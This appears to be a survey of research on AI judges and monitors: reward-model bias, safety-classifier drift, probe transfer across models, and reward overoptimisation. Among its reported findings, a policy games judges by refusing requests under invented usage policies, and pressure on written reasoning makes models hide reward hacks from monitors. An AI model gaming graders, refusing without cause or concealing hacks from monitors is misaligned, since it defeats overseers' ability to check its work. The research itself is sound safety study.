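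In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) gave the same problems to seven different models. Four were standard maths models, and three were reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. At each step, the model solving the problem wrote five possible continuations, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a process reward model, picked one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without and with this guidance.

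| Author | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | 30 → 36 | 66 → 69 | 24 → 25 |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | 17 → 25 | 40 → 55 | 11 → 16 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | 19 → 22 | 43 → 52 | 10 → 15 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | 11 → 19 | 36 → 48 | 11 → 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48 | 74 → 73 | 34 → 30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | 47 → 46 | 72 → 70 | 15 → 14 |
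| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 42 | 54 → 49 | 15 → 14 |

Guidance from the process reward model helped the standard models in all 12 comparisons and lowered the reasoning models' accuracy in eight of nine. In the ninth, it raised accuracy by a large amount, which conflicts with the paper's statement that guidance consistently failed to help reasoning models. Many of the drops are small enough to be sampling error, since an accuracy of 72% on 500 problems has a standard error of 2 points. It is safer to conclude that guidance usually gave the reasoning models no benefit than that it reliably harmed them.

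Dontsov and colleagues suspect that the thinking format explains this pattern, since the answering model's strength does not. The DeepSeek reasoning model was weaker than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every benchmark, but guidance lowered its accuracy on two of the three. Guidance helped DeepSeekMath-7B, which had been trained with reinforcement learning but had not learned to write out its thinking.

One of their example problems, computing 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, shows how different the text can be. NuminaMath-7B correctly groups the numbers into 50 pairs that each equal −1, then adds 100 by mistake and answers 50. A process reward model should give that last step a low score. Qwen3-8B reaches the correct answer of −50 early, then keeps checking it on shorter sums, with remarks such as "Wait, is that correct?" Such remarks are neither correct nor incorrect mathematical steps, so it isn't clear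 what score they should get.

The researchers also trained a linear model on the activations of each layer of the process reward model to predict the final reward. These linear models explained more than 60% of the variation in rewards from the second layer onwards for reasoning models' text, but almost none until about halfway through the network for standard models' text. The rewards for reasoning models' text may therefore depend more on simple features that early layers can detect.

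They then used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features that people can try to interpret. Of 50 features that were much more active on reasoning models' text, 40 responded to formatting such as spacing, punctuation and special characters. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers had selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, and formatting is an obvious difference. Changing those features and checking whether the rewards changed would be a better test. The experiments also cover only one process reward model, and the researchers didn't have its full training data.

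### Judges that favour their own or related models

Both answers in each of Singh and colleagues' pairs came from the same author, so the pairs couldn't be used to test whether a judge prefers particular authors. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to everything an author writes, the bonus cancels within the pair, just as the free constant for each prompt does in a reward model, but it doesn't cancel when a developer compares two authors. Suppose an otherwise accurate judge adds half a point to answers from its own model family. A shop replaces an unrelated chatbot whose answers deserve an average of 6.3 with a related one whose answers deserve 6.0. The judge's average score rises from 6.3 to 6.5, even though the answers got worse.

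A judge may pick its own answers often because they are better, so counting those picks doesn't measure its bias toward them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the others did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen still ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text.

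Difficult questions can make a judge seem to favor its own answers even when it has no such bias. A model that got a question wrong may make the same mistake when judging it, and so prefer its own wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring how often the judge prefers a wrong answer from a different but equally capable model, and counting only the excess over this baseline as self-preference.

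Style is a likely reason for the bias that remains when judges don't know the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had selected from a shared list. The selections differed between models but contained no writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared, and after controls for quality and strictness, judges slightly favoured other models' selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false. Hiding names therefore removes one source of bias but leaves any preference for familiar writing.

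The evidence on whether judges favour related models is mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Gemma judge preferred a smaller Gemma model by 3.8 points more than other judges did, and a Llama judge favoured its own family by 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, did find a positive preference in 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. Whether a judge favours or penalises its own family may therefore depend on the task and the model versions.

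Family preference can affect safety verdicts too. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts with a regression that controlled for each judge's strictness and each author's failure rate. Judges were somewhat less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family. A developer who uses related models to write and judge responses could therefore miss some safety failures.

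Self-preference may partly be another effect of familiarity. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links the bias to how probable a text is under the judge model. The paper also records this probability for each response, to test whether the preference for related models changes after controlling for it.

### Safety classifiers on different authors and wordings

The author model can also change for safety classifiers that read responses. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of these classifiers on ten models' responses to jailbreak attempts, with separate results for each model. They measured accuracy with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the classifier catches). The table shows the lowest and highest F1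 scores for five of the classifiers, with the author model in brackets.

| Classifier | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4% (Llama 2) | 74.6% (Koala) | 10.5% (Llama 2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0% (Llama 2) | 91.2% (Starling) | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 31.2% (Llama 2) | 89.3% (Zephyr) | 22.2% (Solar) | 40.8% (Llama 2) |
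| MD-Judge | 55.6% (Llama 2) | 92.6% (Zephyr) | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| WildGuard | 80.0% (Llama 2) | 94.5% (Zephyr) | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |

Calibration varied as much as accuracy, and higher accuracy didn't always come with better calibration. Llama Guard had its lowest F1 but also its lowest calibration error on Llama 2's answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that classifiers generalise poorly if their training responses come from a single model. Aegis-Guard was trained on responses from Mistral and Llama Guard on responses from internal Llama checkpoints, while WildGuard was trained on responses from a wider range of models and its F1 varied less. But that explanation doesn't easily fit the results on Llama 2. Its responses should have been among the most similar to Llama Guard's training data, yet eight of the nine classifiers had their lowest F1 on them.

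F1 also depends on the share of responses that are harmful. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If half of a model's responses are harmful, the classifier's F1 is 84%. If only 5% are, its F1 is 43%, though its error rates are the same. A model that refuses most attacks would lower every classifier's F1, and this may be what happened with Llama 2.

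Refusals may also cause extra false alarms. Liu and colleagues paired a blank response, which can't be harmful, with safe and unsafe prompts and tested three versions of Llama Guard on the pairs. On average, Llama Guard 3 put the probability that the blank response was safe at 63% after safe prompts and 16% after unsafe ones. A classifier that relies this much on the prompt could flag a polite refusal because the request was dangerous.

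A different model can also phrase the same content differently. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) report that a classifier scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 for safety and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41. They had a language model reword responses and measured how often at least one rewording changed the verdict of each of six classifiers. Verdicts changed for fewer than 1% of the responses a classifier had confidently called safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The second group was probably small, since its rates include round values such as 50.00% and 75.00%. Some rewordings may also have changed the meaning, since the model that checked them was small.

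When the researchers rewrote responses in more unusual styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, the share of confidently safe verdicts that changed rose from 0.25% to 6.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and from 0.06% to 18.9% for Granite Guardian of the same size. Training the classifiers to give all rewordings of a response similar scores reduced changes under ordinary rewording, but raised the shares for unusual styles to 10.0% and 26.9%, respectively. Such training can therefore make a classifier less consistent on kinds of rewording that its training data lacks.

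*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, examines a classifier's ranking separately from its threshold. It tested safety classifiers on cases about data protection, finance and other regulated areas, which differ from the classifiers' usual training data.

| Classifier | AUROC | F1 at the built-in threshold | F1 after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
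| Qwen3Guard-8B | 0.91 | 16% | 80% |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.88 | 12% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.75 | 27% | 58% |

Qwen3Guard still ranked most violations above compliant cases, but its built-in threshold was almost useless. Recalibrating with a budget of ten labelled pairs recovered much of the lost performance. The audit involved a new subject and a new definition of a violation, but the same author model, so its results don't establish how much a new author alone would change the scores. They suggest that a developer who replaces an author model should check the classifier's error rates at the threshold in use as well as its AUROC.

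## Activation monitors when the monitored model is replaced

An activation probe takes the internal activations of the model it monitors as input, so replacing that model changes the input in two ways. The new model writes different answers, and it represents even the same text with different activations.

### Different text and different coordinates

Let $h_m(x,y)$ be the activation vector that model $m$ computes for prompt $x$ and response $y$. When a developer replaces model A with model B, the responses come from $\pi_B$ instead of $\pi_A$, which is response shift. The vectors also come from $h_B$ instead of $h_A$, which is a *change of representation*. Response shift alone doesn't change a judge's error on any given text, but a change of representation can make a probe misjudge a text that it used to get right. Running the same text through both models isolates this effect.

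The new model's activation vectors may be the wrong length for the old probe. Qwen2.5-3B's have 2,048 coordinates and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096. Probes can also fail when the lengths match. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates. The moved probes had an average AUROC of 0.48 on trivia questions and 0.50 on safety labels, no better than guessing. Individual trivia results ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, so some probes tended to score positive cases below negative ones.

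Ordinary training does not determine which activation coordinates a model uses to represent a given feature. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with its first two activation coordinates swapped, and with the weights that use them swapped to match. The two models give identical outputs, but a harmful request at (3, 1) in model A is at (1, 3) in model B. A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first scores the request 2 in model A and −2 in model B.

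Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a limit on this freedom in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Under standard conditions, if two models give identical output scores, an invertible affine map turns the final-layer vectors of one into those of the other. An affine map multiplies each vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so it can rotate, stretch and shift the whole space.

### Replacing coordinates with angles

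Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small network several times from scratch. The coordinates differed each time, but the angles between examples stayed roughly the same. They therefore described each example by its similarity to a fixed set of other examples, called *anchors*. Bakker and Louizos use this idea to move a probe between language models:

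1. Choose the anchors from the training data. They used 300 for trivia and maths and 600 for safety.
2. Run each anchor $a_j$ through the old model and join its activations from all layers into one long vector $g(a_j)$.
3. Compute the same kind of vector for each labelled example $x$, and its angle to every anchor: $$\theta_j(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}.$$
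4. Train a linear probe on these angles.
5. Run the same anchors through the new model, compute the angles there, and apply the probe unchanged.

The last step needs no labels from the new model. Joining the layers also avoids having to match the layers of a deep model to those of a shallow one.

This invented example uses two anchors and two coordinates. Model B's space is model A's space rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in size. A positive score means harmful.

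| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, a request for a bomb recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Anchor 2, a request for a cake recipe | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| New harmful request | (4, 3) | (−6, 8) |
| Ordinary probe: first coordinate minus second | 1 | −14 |
| Angle to anchor 1 | 37° | 37° |
| Angle to anchor 2 | 53° | 53° |
| Anchored probe: angle to anchor 2 minus angle to anchor 1 | 16° | 16° |

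The ordinary probe misses the request in model B, but the anchored probe catches it because rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles. If model B instead tripled only the second coordinate, the request would be at (4, 9), 66° from the first anchor and 24° from the second, and the anchored probe would score it −42°. Adding a constant vector to every activation can also change the angles. Lee and Kondor's theorem allows both changes, so even models with identical outputs can have different angles.

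Bakker and Louizos tested how far real models share the same angles between anchors. They hid which anchor was which and tried to match 600 anchors between two models using only these angles. Random matching would get 0.16% right. On one data set, their method got 47% right within a model family and 5% across families, and on another it got 21% and 10%. Models therefore partly share the arrangement of the anchors, and related models share more of it.

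### How well the anchored probes transferred

For the safety tests, six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered prompts from BeaverTails, a curated safety data set, and Toxic-chat, which comes from real conversations. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and the probes learned to predict its labels. Each model in turn served as the new model. For the last column of the table, the researchers compared how well the other models' probes transferred among those models, then used the best one on the new model. This required no labels from the new model.

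| Test (AUROC) | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, new model (average) | Anchored probe, new model (selected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

Anchoring reduces performance only slightly on the same model, and the transferred probes are far better than guessing. The BeaverTails figure of 0.864 is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.046. Each test set had only 200 answers, and about four of Qwen2.5-3B's answers (2%) were unsafe.

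The losses are larger at a fixed false positive rate. With 10% of safe answers falsely flagged, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe BeaverTails answers on their own model and 64% on a new one. On Toxic-chat, they caught 66% and 53%. The 10% false positive rate is a hundred times the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed in their comparison of classifiers.

In the trivia tests, a probe had to predict the correct option just before the model answered. Transfer was almost perfect on two of the three question sets but much weaker on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. With two options per question, AUROC there fell from 0.891 to 0.731. Most of the loss came from Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 56% of these questions correctly. Probes trained on the other models averaged an AUROC of 0.46 on Llama-3.2-3B, although a probe trained on that model itself worked well.

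Across all the trivia tests, probes transferred better to models that answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.98. This may be because a transferred probe partly detects which option the model is about to choose. That signal transfers almost perfectly, and it matches the correct option whenever the model is right. If this is the explanation, the high trivia scores are weak evidence that different models represent correctness in the same way.

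The researchers also transferred the selected probes to models outside the original group. The table compares the transferred probes with anchored probes trained on each new model.

| New model | BeaverTails: moved / own | Toxic-chat: moved / own | Maths: moved / own |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 / 0.951 | 0.876 / 0.896 | |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 / 0.856 | 0.726 / 0.869 | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 / 0.852 | 0.669 / 0.731 | 0.524 / 0.787 |

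The BeaverTails results are uncertain because only 1% to 5% of these models' answers were unsafe, and one of OLMo's three test sets contained no unsafe answers. The maths result is more reliable. On a test set of 500 problems, the probe predicted after 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer would be correct. The moved probe was close to chance on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787, so the activations contained information that the moved probe couldn't extract. GPT-OSS was the only model in the maths tests that routes each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, but it differs from the others in too many ways to tell whether this caused the failure.

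Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict such failures from unlabelled data. Several measures of how similarly two models arrange their examples had little or no consistent relationship with how well probes transferred between them. A developer therefore needs some labelled cases from the new model to check whether the old probe works on it.

### Same or new model, same or new data

The experiments cover all four combinations of same or new model and same or new data. In the table, all AUROCs for a given test set are computed on the same examples, so differences in example difficulty can't explain the gaps between them. The trivia figures are averages over three question sets, each in a two-option and a four-option version.

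| Tested on | Probe trained on | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-chat | Same model | 0.875 | 0.702 |
| | Another model | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| BeaverTails | Same model | 0.949 | 0.855 |
| | Another model | 0.864 | 0.796 |
| Trivia | Same model | 0.937 | 0.870 |
| | Another model | 0.896 | 0.861 |

Changing the data lowered AUROC by 0.173 on Toxic-chat, while changing the model lowered it by 0.039. The drops were 0.067 and 0.041, respectively, on trivia, and 0.094 and 0.085 on BeaverTails, which are too close to separate. But which change matters more depends on the models and data sets the researchers chose. On BeaverTails, probes moved to the three outside models scored 0.16 to 0.28 below probes trained on those models.

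This comparison can show whether a monitor performs worse on new prompts or on a new model, and whether the two problems compound. On Toxic-chat, changing both lowered AUROC by slightly more than the sum of the separate falls, while on the other two tests it lowered AUROC by less than the sum. The comparison can't show why monitors perform worse on a new model in the safety tests, because each model wrote its own answers, so both the text and the representation changed. Running the old model's answers through the new model would separate the two effects. In the trivia tests, all models received the same questions and the probe ran before the model answered, so the fall of 0.041 involves no response shift.

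Anchoring did little for new safety prompts. When probes were trained on one safety data set and tested on the other, with the model unchanged, ordinary probes scored 0.727 on Toxic-chat and 0.839 on BeaverTails, close to the anchored probes' 0.702 and 0.855. Anchoring helped more in maths. When probes trained on competition problems were tested on school-level ones, the anchored probe scored 0.753 and the ordinary one 0.630. Kramár and colleagues' probes failed on long prompts, and Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors failed on new types of lie, also without a change of model.

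### Fine-tuning and quantisation

Developers update a model more often than they replace it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the frozen probes on the same prompts after each update, so only the representation changed. Some updates quantised the model. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

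| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, added matrices kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The cases are combinations of probe, layer and update on only two models, so they are far from independent. Still, the contrast is large and appears in both models. Duan suggests that quantisation leaves activations nearly unchanged because it is designed to preserve what a model does, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

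The damage also depended on what the probe detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Bakker and Louizos found this second kind less stable, using the same prompts but different fine-tuning data. On Qwen2.5-7B, their ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.08 AUROC after training on at most 512 examples, while probes that combined six layers and used anchors lost no more than 0.012. Part of this advantage may come from combining layers, since anchored single-layer probes did worse than ordinary ones on this model in most settings.

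In most of Duan's cases the information had moved rather than disappeared. In a check of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. A cheaper repair runs unlabelled prompts through both versions and fits a map from the new activations to the old. If $h_{\text{old}} \approx M h_{\text{new}} + c$, then a linear probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives the score

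$$w^\top h_{\text{old}} + b \approx (M^\top w)^\top h_{\text{new}} + (w^\top c + b),$$

so the old probe becomes a new one with weights $M^\top w$. Duan counts this kind of realignment as successful in all 111 cases that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since recovering half the loss was enough, but the personal-information probes did return to about 0.86, their level before the update.

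*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on a model still in training fell to near chance within another 1,500 training steps. An affine map restored them, but a rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance. Rotation preserves angles, so the remaining drift must include changes that anchors can't fully cancel.

Learned maps can also translate activations between different models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a probe moved from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits its maps on neutral text without labels. A learned map can undo stretching and shifting, but each pair of models needs its own, and a full map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces requires estimating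 almost 17 million matrix entries.

### A stable AUROC with a broken threshold

Most of these results are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed through 16 public model updates. In 18 tests, AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in another.

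False positives rose the most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. When version 0.2 of the instruction-tuned model replaced version 0.1, the probe produced far fewer false positives, but the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973, and a developer who checked only AUROC would have approved both updates.

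Shire and Kim corrected the false positive rate without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold from the resulting scores. In nine tests on their first group of updates, this brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realigning the activations was less reliable. With one common way of fitting the realignment map, the false positive rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, so a developer who realigns the activations should also reset the threshold.

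## Answers that change because a model is optimised against the judge

When a shop replaces its chatbot, the new answers usually differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the judge. This is *incidental* response shift. Response shift is *optimised* when the judge's scores determine which answers become more common, such as when a developer keeps the highest-scoring of several drafts or trains a model to earn higher scores. An incidental shift may make answers that the judge scores wrongly more or less common. Optimisation favours answers that score highly, whether because they are good or because the judge overrates them.

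### Selecting for the judge's errors

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers contain an invented quotation, and a reward model wrongly scores these answers above all others. The developer uses *best-of-n* selection, in which the chatbot drafts $n$ answers to each question and the customer receives the one with the highest score. The customer then receives an invented quotation whenever at least one draft contains one. The probability of this is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 15% with 16 drafts and 63% with 100.

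The flaw barely lowers a reward model's score on a held-out test. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed answer, so a reward model that ranks all of those pairs incorrectly and 80% of the others correctly would score 78.4% overall. That 1.6-point drop is close to the sampling error on a test set of 1,000 pairs, which is about 1.3 points.

The opposite error does much less damage, although a held-out test counts the two equally. If the reward model wrongly scored that same 1% of answers below all others, it would select one only if every draft was such an answer. The customer might miss an occasional good answer but would receive another in its place.

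We can calculate how far best-of-n moves the distribution of answers. Rank each answer by $u$, the share of the chatbot's answers that score below it. For a single random draft, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ drafts, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence from the original distribution is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so

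$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

| Drafts | KL divergence in nats | Chance that a flawed answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that no two answers tie, but it doesn't depend on how good the judge is. Best-of-100 moves the distribution by 3.6 nats whether the judge is excellent or only counts words.

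### The overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human preferences. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a chatbot against each proxy, and scored the chatbot's answers with the gold model.

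The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimisation. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. In best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.25, the gain would be 0.90 with 16 drafts, peak at 1.00 with about 150, and fall to 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

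Larger proxies generally reached higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning (RL) needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, though RL reached a higher peak gold score.

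Random error in the proxy explains only part of this pattern. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean then have a true quality that averages only 1 point above it. This gap would appear even if the proxy had trained on answers from the same chatbot. But true quality would still rise with the proxy score, so such noise can't explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues expect the fall to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution.

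### What later work confirmed and revised

The reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods that have no separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve to win rates judged by GPT-4 as a function of KL divergence, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

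*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* repeated the gold-judge design with LLM judges, using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The policy and the judges were trained on separate prompts from the same collection, so the main change was in the responses. Judges that gave only a grade produced the familiar pattern, in which their grades for the policy rose while the gold judge's fell. Policies trained with judges that reasoned before grading earned very high grades from the gold judge too.

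A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B learned to earn those high grades by refusing the request, citing a usage policy that it had invented to fit the request, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these refusals high grades even though its instructions included a rule against text written to win high scores. GPT-4.1, the judge in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, also favoured them, and the policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons there against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Testing the judges on fixed answers gave little warning, because after fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in their agreement with the gold judge.

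This shows that the gold-judge design can reveal only errors that the gold judge doesn't share. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design left out mismatches between the labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a judge, and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones. In the 2026 experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters was strong enough to manipulate a judge.

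Optimisation can also hide misbehaviour from monitors that read a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

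### What a penalty on distance limits

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\hat r$ is the judge's score, the ideal policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

The penalty therefore limits how much more common an answer can become for a given advantage in score. Suppose flawed answers again start at 1% and score 3 points more than all other answers, which have equal scores. The share of flawed answers rises to 2.7% with $\lambda = 3$, 17% with $\lambda = 1$, and 80% with $\lambda = 0.5$. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at 0%.

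But the penalty applies equally to deserved and mistaken high scores. If the 1% were excellent answers with the same advantage in score, their share would rise by exactly as much, so a stronger penalty holds back improvements as well as errors. A small distance from the starting model also doesn't guarantee safety, because a policy that always gave the flawed kind of answer could be only $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, away.

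The usual penalty also averages the distance over prompts. An average of 1 nat could mean no change on nine tenths of the prompts and 10 nats on the rest, which is as far as best-of-60,000 sampling moves the distribution. Developers who track only the average could miss heavy optimisation on one subject.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model, but not the gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The later experiment with reasoning judges also showed no benefit from a KL penalty, and its default setup had no penalty.

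How much distance is useful depends on how much preference data the judge learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true quality for a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

$$\text{Gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ were 1%, the limit would stop rising at $K = 2.6$ nats with 600 comparisons and at $K = 8.7$ nats with 300,000, so 500 times as much data would increase this value of $K$ only a little more than threefold.

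The limit levels off but doesn't fall. In the same model, a proxy that makes the best possible use of the data would never cause true quality to decline, because its average score for any policy would equal the policy's average true quality. True quality can therefore decline only if the proxy systematically misjudges some of the answers that optimisation favours.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact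 formula, although the square-root curve fit significantly better for the two larger models when the labels had no noise.

These experiments don't isolate the effect of more comparisons. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so larger data sets also had more prompts, from 2 to 1,000. The test prompts were all new, so some of the improvement may come from better coverage of questions rather than answers. The researchers also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning.

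### Better benchmark scores, worse training

A reward model that chooses well among a model's existing answers may still be a poor source of rewards for training that model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, on most of which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection.

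The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with reinforcement learning. They built each reward model from either Tulu or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on the Tulu preference collection, the Skywork collection, or both. The prompts for reinforcement learning also came from the Tulu collection. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

| Starting model and data for the reward model | Number | Benchmark | Best-of-16 | After RL |
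|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, with Tulu data or both collections | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama Instruct, with Tulu data or both | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Tulu, deliberately trained on reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

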